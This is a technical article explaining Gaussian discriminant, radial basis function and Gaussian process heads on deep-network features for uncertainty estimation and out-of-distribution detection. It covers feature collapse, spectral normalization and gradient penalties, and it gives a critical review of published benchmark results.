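# Gaussian discriminant and radial basis function heads on deep features for uncertainty-aware classification

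## What a distance-sensitive classifier is

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The probabilities sum to one for any input, so a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes will also assign a picture of a shoe to one of them, sometimes with high confidence. A distance-sensitive classifier also gives each prediction a score that rises as the input gets farther from the training data. A user can then set a threshold and send inputs that score above it, such as the shoe picture, to a person instead of accepting the predicted class.

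Most designs leave most of the network largely unchanged and modify or supplement its last layer. The replacements come from older statistical methods, namely Gaussian discriminant analysis, radial basis functions and Gaussian processes. Their main advantage is that they need only one network and one pass through it per input, while an ensemble, the usual baseline, trains and runs several networks.

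### Extractor and head

Any such classifier splits into two parts. The feature extractor consists of all the layers before the last, and it maps an input $x$ to a vector of features $z = h(x)$, typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The head is the last layer, which turns $z$ into class predictions. In an ordinary network the head is linear. It holds one weight vector $w_k$ per class, takes the inner product $w_k^\top z$ as that class's score (the logit), and converts the $K$ logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

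$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top z)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j^\top z)}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence.

With two classes, an input whose first logit exceeds its second by 2 gets a confidence of 0.88. Doubling every entry of $z$ widens the gap to 4 and raises the confidence to 0.98, and multiplying the original $z$ by five gives a gap of 10 and a confidence of 0.99995. This calculation doesn't use the training data. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues trace this fault to the linear head, which measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes. A point can be very far from every boundary and also very far from every training example.

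*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the problem extends from the head to the whole network when the network is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Multiplying an input by a growing factor moves it outward along a ray, which eventually enters a region and never leaves it. In that region each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. Under a very mild condition on the weights, the confidence tends to 1 for almost every starting input. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only delays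 this. In the paper's experiments, the median factor needed to bring noise images to 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a digit classifier and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of colour images.

The theorem matters less for photographs than it seems to, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues concede this, and their measurements support it. Their ordinary digit classifier had a mean confidence of 0.99 on digits and 0.65 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that plain softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% on common image tests. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs typically add 1 to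 5 points. Their explanation is that a deep network learns to respond to whatever distinguishes its classes. An unfamiliar image mostly lacks those traits, so its feature vector is short, and short vectors get low confidence.

Pearce and colleagues trained a small residual network on each of five image collections, using the other four as unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, detected the unfamiliar data with a mean AUROC of 88.4%. A density model fitted to the same features reached 92.6%, so changing the head gained about 4 points. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to unfamiliar inputs whose features coincide with those of familiar ones. This problem, called feature collapse, arises in the extractor, and a head that receives only the features cannot correct it.

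### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the labels. A classifier should be uncertain about a digit written halfway between a 1 and a 7, for example, because people would also disagree about its label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data near the input, so the same classifier should have high epistemic uncertainty about a photograph of clothing. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) give a practical way to distinguish the two in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Adding the input to the training set and updating the model should reduce epistemic uncertainty but leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged.

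A softmax head can learn to express the first kind by putting half its probability on 1 and half on 7, but it cannot reliably express the second. Mukhoti and colleagues showed this with a digit collection to which they had added ambiguous digits. Softmax entropy was high on the ambiguous digits, as it should be. On pictures of clothing it ranged from low to high, and it could differ for the same picture between networks trained on the same data. A user who rejects inputs above some entropy would therefore reject the ambiguous digits but accept much of the clothing. This failure tends to go unnoticed on standard image collections because they contain few ambiguous examples, which is a reason to read the favourable softmax results above with some care. Pearce and colleagues restrict their claims to such data.

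Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, blur that makes a 3 look like an 8 is irreducible for a classifier that receives only the blurred image, although a sharper camera would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty also covers more than distance from the training data. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, include errors from the training procedure and from a poorly chosen network structure. A distance score captures only the part due to missing data, so it may well be low for an input that the network gets wrong for one of those other reasons.

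### Distance awareness

The usual formal definition comes from Liu and colleagues. A classifier is distance aware if some summary $u(x)$ of its predictive distribution, such as the entropy or the variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{train}})\big)$$

where $d$ is the average distance between $x$ and the training inputs and $v$ is a monotonic function, here an increasing one. Distance-sensitive heads aim at this property, more or less closely.

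Their argument for distance sensitivity assumes the worst case, in which nothing constrains the true labels outside the training domain. The prediction that minimises the worst possible loss is then a mixture of the network's learned distribution, weighted by the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and a uniform distribution, weighted by the remaining probability. A classifier therefore needs to estimate the probability that an input belongs to the training domain, and distance is the natural basis for that estimate. The assumption is pessimistic. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer treatment of the same method, gives the example of a pickup truck shown to a classifier that has a class for trucks. Spreading the probability evenly over all classes would discard the sensible guess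 that it is a truck.

The average in the definition also causes a problem if taken literally. If half the training data lies at −5 on a line and half at +5, the average squared distance, which the original definition uses, is 25 at the empty midpoint and 50 at the centre of either cluster. The midpoint would therefore count as more familiar than the data. Practical heads avoid this by measuring the distance to the nearest class centre, or by giving nearby training points most of the weight.

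A larger gap in the definition is that it does not specify the metric, which only has to be "suitable". For sentences, Liu and colleagues intend distance to measure difference in meaning rather than the number of edits that turn one sentence into the other. For images, squared distance between pixels works poorly. Shifting a photograph of a dog by a few pixels changes many pixel values but not the content, so a photograph of a cat on the same lawn may be closer to the original than the shifted photograph is. The heads therefore measure distance between features, on the assumption that training has made the feature extractor ignore unimportant changes. This works only to the extent that feature distance reflects meaningful differences between inputs, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

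### The heads

Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the features and classifies by Bayes' rule. Uncertainty is scored either by the density of $z$ under these Gaussians, with low density meaning high uncertainty, or by the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from $z$ to a class mean, measured in units of that class's spread in each direction. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to deep networks.

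A radial basis function (RBF) head keeps a centroid for each class and outputs a value that decays exponentially with the squared distance from it. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced DUQ, a method that uses the distance to the closest centroid as its measure of uncertainty. Unlike the outputs of a linear head, those of an RBF head all approach zero far from every centroid, so the differences between them vanish. Hein and colleagues proved that, as these distances grow, a softmax over a classical RBF network on the raw inputs tends to $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes.

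A Gaussian process head places a probability distribution over the functions that could map features to class scores. Applying its kernel to learned features is called deep kernel learning, and the network and the Gaussian process are usually trained jointly.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian. The kernel supplies the covariances. The most common choice here is the RBF kernel,

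$$k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

which equals 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate, at a rate that the length scale $\ell$ sets. Before any data arrives, the function has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere. This is the prior.

The formulas are simplest when the targets are real numbers with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ now stand for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of the $N$ training points, $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between a new point $z_*$ and those training points, and $y$ for the targets. The prediction at $z_*$ has

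$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Far from the data, every entry of $k_*$ is close to 0, so the mean returns to 0, the variance returns to 1, and the prediction falls back to the prior. With a single noise-free training point, the variance is $1 - k^2$, which is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at one length scale, 0.98 at two and 0.9999 at three. Because the variance levels off so quickly, inputs at ten and fifty length scales are practically indistinguishable. This does no harm if the aim is to reject both, but a badly chosen $\ell$ can also give ordinary test inputs a variance close to 1.

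For classification, each class has its own function, and a softmax turns the function values into probabilities. Far from the data, all the functions have the same mean and variance again, so the averaged probabilities are uniform. The exact calculation has no closed form, and inverting an $N \times N$ matrix takes time proportional to $N^3$, so practical GP heads use approximations.

We also have to choose $\ell$ and, in deep kernel learning, the weights of the extractor. The traditional criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training labels after averaging over everything it treats as uncertain. For a GP, this means averaging over all functions in proportion to their prior probability. The marginal likelihood is low if the kernel is too inflexible to fit the labels, or so flexible that it spreads probability over many possible labellings and leaves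 little for the observed one.

### How to measure success

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and a new head should not lower it much. Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy: about 80% of predictions made at 80% confidence should be right, and the error averages the discrepancy over confidence levels. Liu and colleagues note that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated even if it ignores its input and relies on the overall label frequencies. Log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the true label, avoids this problem because only the true distribution maximises it in expectation. It also penalises confident mistakes heavily, since a probability of 0.9 on the true label contributes −0.1 and one of 0.01 contributes −4.6.

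All of these need correct labels, which an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that comes from a different source than the training data, may not have. The standard measure for OOD detection is the AUROC introduced earlier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it does not provide a threshold or guarantee how many inputs a given threshold would reject.

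An AUROC means little without the name of the OOD set. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs do not. The large benchmark in *probly*, a software package by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), follows common practice for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which holds closely related classes from outside the 1,000, and NINCO, whose compilers checked each image by hand to exclude the training classes. Its far-OOD sets are close-up textures and wildlife pictures from iNaturalist. The choice of OOD set can affect the AUROC more than the choice of method. In tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, the same softmax network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images in ten classes, had an AUROC of 94.4% against house numbers and 89.4% against CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different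 classes.

The standard baseline for these methods is the deep ensemble, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed as a source of uncertainty estimates. It averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. Epistemic uncertainty is high where the networks disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard. In the benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, a single ImageNet model took roughly 3 hours to train and an ensemble about 25. Using ten networks raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.779 to 0.820, but the near-OOD AUROC only from 0.777 to 0.783. Ensembles are also not distance-sensitive by construction. Liu and colleagues point out that if every member is overconfident in the same region far from the data, the average is overconfident there too.

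## Training features that preserve distance

The extractor has to prevent feature collapse, and training it for accuracy alone doesn't ensure that it will. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, the DUQ paper, shows why with an example that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of $x_1$, flipped with a small probability. The most accurate classifier uses only $x_1$, so an extractor that outputs $x_1$ and drops $x_2$ loses no accuracy. But this extractor gives $(1, 1000)$ the same features as $(1, 0)$, an ordinary training point, even though the first point's $x_2$ is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. Every head will therefore give the two points the same score.

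Such a collapse is sometimes what the user wants. If $x_2$ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. But if the two numbers are medical measurements, a value of 1000 probably means a broken instrument or a very sick patient, and a person should look at it. The training data could be identical in both cases, so the designer has to decide which variation the features should preserve. Convolutional networks already build in one such decision, because they respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the image. An extractor that must represent $x_2$ also uses capacity on variation irrelevant to the label, which may reduce accuracy.

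Collapse can go further than dropping an irrelevant input. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two classes that form round clouds of points in a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a marked point far from both clouds ended up among one class's features. With a Gaussian process head, maximising the marginal likelihood further encourages collapse.

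### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The usual remedy is to limit how much the extractor $h$ can change distances. It is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower bound, often called sensitivity, rules out collapse. In the example above, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1000)$ are 1,000 apart, so with $L_1 = 0.01$ their features must be at least 10 apart. The upper bound, called smoothness, prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way, which would harm generalisation.

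The condition depends on how one measures distance between inputs, and researchers disagree about whether it preserves meaningful distances. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together lead the features to do so, because the upper bound limits the response to meaningless pixel changes and the lower bound maintains the response to real changes in content. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the constraint always refers to a chosen metric, in practice the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is not meaningful for images. The mathematics supports this objection, because the lower bound applies to a slightly shifted copy of a photograph as well as to a change of subject. The constraint may still produce useful features, but only experiments can show whether it does.

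### The gradient penalty

DUQ adds a term to the training loss:

$$\lambda \Big( \big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x) \big\rVert^2 - 1 \Big)^2$$

Here $K_c(x)$ is the output of the RBF head for class $c$, the gradient is taken with respect to the input, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is called two-sided because it is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows when the gradient is longer or shorter. A one-sided version, $\lambda \max(0, \lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \rVert^2 - 1)$, penalizes only gradients longer than 1. It enforces smoothness, but a constant function, which maps every input to the same point, incurs no penalty. On the two-moons problem, in which the classes are interleaved crescents in a plane, DUQ with the two-sided penalty was confident only near the crescents. With the one-sided penalty or no penalty, regions of high confidence extended far beyond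 the data.

The two-sided penalty can also miss collapse, because the gradient at a point is a single direction and the penalty has no effect on directions at right angles to it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so 3,071 directions are left unconstrained. In the two-feature example, the function $x_1$ has the gradient $(1, 0)$, whose length is exactly 1, so the penalty is zero even though the function ignores $x_2$. The DUQ paper acknowledges that collapse still seems mathematically possible and calls its argument for the penalty speculative.

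The evidence for the penalty is experimental. With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as OOD data, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. With clothing as training data and digits as OOD data, a small penalty weight raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but a weight of 1 lowered it to 0.934. Penalising the whole feature vector would constrain more directions, but it requires the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel. Random estimates made this computation feasible but gave unsatisfactory results on larger images.

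### Spectral normalization and residual connections

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), the method of Liu and colleagues, relies on the architecture. A residual network consists of blocks that compute $x + g(x)$. A shortcut carries the block's input forward unchanged, and a residual branch $g$, usually a pair of convolutions, adds a correction. Suppose that $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c$ below 1. By the triangle inequality, the outputs for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ satisfy

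$$\lVert x + g(x) - x' - g(x') \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert x - x' \rVert - \lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \;\ge\; (1 - c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The branch can bring the two points closer by at most a fraction $c$ of the distance between them, so they never meet. Adding the two lengths instead of subtracting them gives an upper factor of $1 + c$. These factors multiply across blocks, so a stack of $L$ blocks scales distances by a factor between $(1-c)^L$ and $(1+c)^L$.

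Spectral normalization is used to keep $c$ small. A linear layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of $W$, its largest singular value. ReLUs never increase a distance, so a branch made of linear layers and ReLUs stretches distances by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. Power iteration estimates each norm. It starts with a random vector $v$, multiplies it by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round turns $v$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and the length of $Wv$ approaches the spectral norm from below. Weights change little between training steps, so one round per step is usually enough. If the estimate exceeds a chosen bound, spectral normalization scales the matrix down to meet it. For example, with a bound of 3 and an estimate of 5, it multiplies every weight by 0.6. Otherwise,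 it leaves the matrix unchanged.

A convolution is a linear map, but its full matrix is so large that computing the exact singular values is impractical. For convolutions larger than 1 by 1, van Amersfoort and colleagues use an approximation that can underestimate the norm, so the layer may stretch distances by more than the nominal bound.

Batch normalization weakens the distance bound more. The layer divides each channel $i$ by its standard deviation $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_i}$ and multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma_i$, so it can stretch distances by up to the largest value of $|\gamma_i| / \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_i}$. SNGP does not limit this stretching because it constrains only the convolutions. When van Amersfoort and colleagues examined 15 ordinary Wide-ResNets, which are residual networks with many channels per layer, 95% of the channel factors were above 1 and the largest were around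 12. Their method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), puts a Gaussian process head on a constrained extractor and also bounds batch normalization by shrinking $\gamma$.

A residual network lowers the image resolution at several points, where its shortcuts can't pass their input through unchanged. The standard replacement uses only one pixel from each 2-by-2 patch. In DDU, short for deep deterministic uncertainty, Mukhoti and colleagues average the patch instead. Averaging still merges patches that have the same mean, so downsampling is not bi-Lipschitz. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list this as the main limitation of DUE. DDU also uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

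### What the bound guarantees

Even where the theorem applies, it gives only a weak guarantee for a deep network. With $c = 0.5$ and ten blocks, the lower factor is $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ and the upper one is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so two pairs of inputs that are equally far apart could have feature distances that differ by a factor of about 59,000. Distinct inputs still have distinct features, but a kernel with a fixed length scale may give nearly the same values after a thousandfold shrinkage as after collapse. With $c = 0.1$ the range is a much more useful 0.35 to 2.6, but each block can then do little more than copy its input.

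At $c = 1$ the lower bound is zero. The branch $g(x) = -x$ attains it, since the block then outputs zero for every input. Practical settings allow $c$ well above 1. Liu and colleagues needed a looser bound than the theory allows to get state-of-the-art results with convolutions. DDU and DUE both use a bound of 3 per layer. Mukhoti and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, while van Amersfoort and colleagues took the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Both groups use Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has 12 residual blocks with two convolutions each. At a norm of 3 per convolution, a branch can stretch distances ninefold, even without counting batch normalization. The upper factor for the network is then $10^{12}$, and there is no positive lower factor.

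So the theorem doesn't rule out collapse in the networks people train in practice. These networks may still preserve distance, because a small $c$ is sufficient but not necessary. Two inputs merge only if some branch cancels the difference that the shortcut carries, and a trained branch may rarely do this. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that another mechanism explains the benefit of normalization.

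Feature densities can rule out collapse on a particular OOD set. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that inputs with the same features have the same density under any model of those features. So if the densities of the OOD inputs don't overlap at all with those of held-out familiar inputs, that OOD set has not collapsed onto the familiar data. An overlap is inconclusive, because different feature vectors can have equal density.

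### Reversible networks, cost and stability

Reversible networks rule out exact collapse by construction. A typical layer splits its input into halves $a$ and $b$, passes $a$ on unchanged and replaces $b$ with $b + m(a)$, where $m$ can be any small network. Subtracting $m(a)$ recovers $b$, so a stack of such layers loses no information. But the network can't reduce the size of its representation, and memory use becomes very high. The DUQ paper tested this design with its RBF head. It worked well on the two moons dataset but did not give both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates on larger images. The paper concludes that reducing dimensions is an important part of why classifiers work.

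The gradient penalty can be applied to any architecture, but it requires differentiating through a gradient, which slows training. In DUQ's tests, an epoch took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 27 for DUQ without the penalty and 103 with it, almost as long as the 105 seconds for an ensemble of five. The penalty is also sensitive to its weight $\lambda$ and works poorly with residual connections. Liu and colleagues note that forcing the gradient of $x + g(x)$ to length 1 can push $g$ towards zero, so the block only copies its input.

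Spectral normalization slows training less than DUQ's gradient penalty, though reports differ on how much. van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 107 seconds per epoch for DUE and 103 for the same network with a softmax head, while DUQ took 3.5 times as long as the softmax network. Postels and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50, measured 2.3 to 2.5 milliseconds per training image for DDU and SNGP, 3.7 for DUQ and 1.1 for softmax. The results may differ because power iteration takes the same time for every batch, whatever its size, and so takes a larger share of training time when batches are small. At test time, all these methods took between 0.35 and 0.49 milliseconds per image, against 0.36 for softmax. Training time and stability explain why most later work uses residual networks with spectral normalization.

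### Ablations

In the most detailed test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet and VGG-16, a convolutional network without residual connections, on CIFAR-10, each with and without spectral normalization. They used the GDA density of the features as the uncertainty score. The table gives the AUROC of this score in percent, averaged over 25 runs, with the AUROC of the same networks' softmax entropy in brackets. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

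| Extractor | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 96.1 (94.4) | 90.9 (89.4) | 90.6 (88.4) |
| Wide-ResNet, normalized | 97.9 (94.1) | 91.3 (90.0) | 91.1 (89.1) |
| VGG-16 | 89.3 (85.8) | 86.6 (82.5) | 86.8 (83.1) |
| VGG-16, normalized | 89.6 (87.5) | 86.4 (82.7) | 86.6 (83.3) |

Normalization raised the Wide-ResNet's scores by 1.8 points on SVHN and about 0.4 on the other two sets, and it barely changed the density scores of VGG-16. The gap between the two architectures is much larger, at 4 to 7 points. Mukhoti and colleagues infer that the sensitivity from residual connections matters more than the smoothness from normalization.

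The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion, because the two architectures differ in more than their shortcuts. The Wide-ResNet is also more accurate, at 96.0% against 93.6%. The figures in brackets suggest that the other differences matter. Softmax entropy does not measure feature distance, but without normalization its results for the two architectures differ by 5 to 9 points, more than the density's do. VGG-16 may be worse at OOD detection whatever score is used. Removing only the shortcuts from the Wide-ResNet would have been a cleaner test.

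A second experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence by comparing three networks on the ambiguous digits and clothing pictures described earlier. Softmax entropy gave all three an AUROC of 83% to 84%. Feature density gave 71.4% for LeNet (a small early convolutional network), 89.0% for VGG-16 and 99.9% for a normalized ResNet-18. A general difference in network quality would have affected the softmax scores too, so something about the residual network's features did help the density. The results don't include a ResNet-18 without normalization, so we can't tell how much normalization and shortcuts each contributed.

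Liu and colleagues tested the effect of normalization alone, using a Wide-ResNet with a Gaussian process head and ten runs per setting. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is better when higher but depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, normalization raised the area from 0.976 to 0.990 with SVHN as the OOD data and from 0.887 to 0.905 with CIFAR-100. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the area from 0.876 to 0.923 with SVHN and from 0.746 to 0.801 with CIFAR-10. Normalization did not help networks trained on CIFAR-100 when they had an ordinary linear head, where the area went from 0.882 to 0.879 with SVHN and stayed at 0.745 with CIFAR-10.

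In theory, preserved distances should help only a head that measures them. But when Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, normalization raised the AUROC of plain softmax entropy on SVHN from 77.4% to 85.4% and left that of feature density at 87.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised the AUROC of feature density from 78.1% to 83.1%. Normalization seems to help more often than it hurts, but part of the gain may come from ordinary regularization. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report larger gains for Gaussian process heads, but they changed the architecture along with the normalization, so those gains can't be attributed to normalization alone.

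### Regularization strength and shifted data

If distance preservation improves the uncertainty score, stronger regularization should improve it further, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training small networks on handwritten digits at various regularization strengths and then rotating the test digits by up to 180 degrees. They scored each network by how well its uncertainty ranked correct predictions ahead of wrong ones. For DUQ, the correlation between regularization strength and score was −0.83, so a stronger gradient penalty went with a worse ranking. The correlation was −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP, but these signs are hard to interpret because a smaller parameter means stronger regularization in both methods, and the paper does not make clear whether a positive correlation favors stronger or weaker regularization. The only clear positive correlation was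 0.76 for MIR, which doesn't constrain distances. MIR trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from the features, which discourages the extractor from discarding information.

This is weak evidence against spectral normalization. The extractors were plain networks with three hidden layers of 100 units, and the description mentions no residual connections. Without residual connections, spectral normalization's upper bound on each layer does not prevent collapse. The DUQ result is more troubling, because the gradient penalty does not need them.

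The same study compared methods on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, each at five severity levels. The task was again to separate correct from wrong predictions. Postels and colleagues call this calibration, although it concerns ranking and not the match between confidence and accuracy. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.782, SNGP 0.833 and an ensemble 0.850. DUQ reached 0.773 and DDU's feature density only 0.673. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, where the networks labelled every pixel, DDU fell to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only one of these methods that consistently beats softmax entropy, but in the driving scenes the two scored about the same (0.853 and 0.854).

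SNGP derives its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities, whereas feature density does not use them. A blurred picture of a ship may be unlike anything in the training set but still easy to classify, and a crisp picture may be ambiguous between two classes. DDU applies density only as a first filter and then uses softmax entropy for the inputs that pass. A test of density alone is therefore a little unfair to DDU, but poor results on such a test are still a reason for caution about using density to predict errors.

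In this study, DDU also did badly at OOD detection, which it should do well. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, Postels and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.663 on SVHN and 0.638 on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.948 and 0.900 for the same architecture. The networks in the later study were 88% accurate, against 95% in the earlier one, so the training must have differed considerably. The performance of feature density appears to depend heavily on how well the extractor is trained, perhaps more than on the distance constraint. The best detector in the later study, with AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.921, had no distance constraint. It used contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network to tell individual images apart, along with heavier data augmentation and a longer training schedule.

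### Pulling features towards class centres

Some training methods make each class compact. Centre loss, for example, penalises the distance between an input's features and the centre of its class. This can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect by their distance to the centres, because it removes variation within each class, and an unfamiliar input may differ from the training data in that variation.

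Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss. Removing centre loss raised the average AUROC over SVHN, a subset of CIFAR-100 and random noise from 0.937 to 0.948, and lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 93.1%. Ray suggests that this is because centre loss shrinks the space between classes and distorts the covariance used to compute the Mahalanobis distance, but does not test either effect directly.

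The evidence for the effect is thin. The comparison uses one run of each version. Five runs with centre loss had averages between 0.921 and 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the difference of 0.012 is not much larger than the variation between runs. The single run without centre loss scored higher than all five, but that would happen one time in six if centre loss made no difference. The score also combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other quantities, using a small network trained on noise and on SVHN images separate from those in the test. Only the CIFAR-100 subset came from a source wholly unfamiliar to this network, and there the AUROC rose from 0.896 to 0.908. The paper's text also contradicts its table of results in places. Repeating the comparison over several seeds, with the Mahalanobis distance alone as the score, would take little compute. It would matter most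 for RBF heads, whose training loss pulls features towards class centroids much as centre loss does.

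## Fitting a Gaussian discriminant head to a trained network

A Gaussian discriminant head requires no further training of the network. It uses an existing extractor, usually one trained with an ordinary softmax head, and a single pass over the training set supplies the rest. The extractor turns each training input $x_i$ into a vector $z_i = h(x_i)$ of $D$ features. For each class $c$, which has $N_c$ of the $N$ training inputs, one then computes a mean, a covariance and a frequency:

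$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c-1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{N_c}{N}$$

For a new input with features $z$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

$$d_c^2(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

As *ReMaD* (2026) explains, this is the ordinary squared distance after whitening, a linear map that removes the correlations between features and gives them all a variance of 1. The distance determines the Gaussian density of $z$ under the class, up to a term for the overall spread of the class:

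$$\log \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c) = -\tfrac12 d_c^2(z) - \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Bayes' rule then gives the class posterior, with the total feature density $q(z)$ as its denominator:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)}{q(z)}, \qquad q(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$$

The posterior indicates which class is most likely, and $q(z)$ measures how familiar the features are. Code should use logarithms throughout because, with hundreds of features, the densities are often too large or too small for a computer to represent.

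### Posterior and density far from the data

Suppose that all classes share one covariance $\Sigma$. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\log \pi_c + \log \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma) = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c - \tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \text{const}$$

The last two terms are the same for every class, so they cancel in the posterior, leaving a softmax over the logits $w_c^\top z + b_c$, with $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and $b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c$. This is an ordinary linear head, so its confidence approaches 1 far from the data. The term $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, which decreases without limit as $z$ moves away, remains only in $q(z)$. Replacing a softmax head with GDA therefore doesn't make the class probabilities more sensitive to distance.

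With a single feature and two equally frequent classes with means +2 and −2 and variance 1, the squared distances from $z = 10$ to the means are 64 and 144. The log-odds for the class at +2 are half the difference, or 40, so its posterior probability is almost 1 even though the point is eight standard deviations from the nearer mean. The log density there is −33.6, compared with −1.6 at $z = 2$. At the midpoint $z = 0$, the posterior is 50:50, but the log density is −2.9, only slightly below that of typical data.

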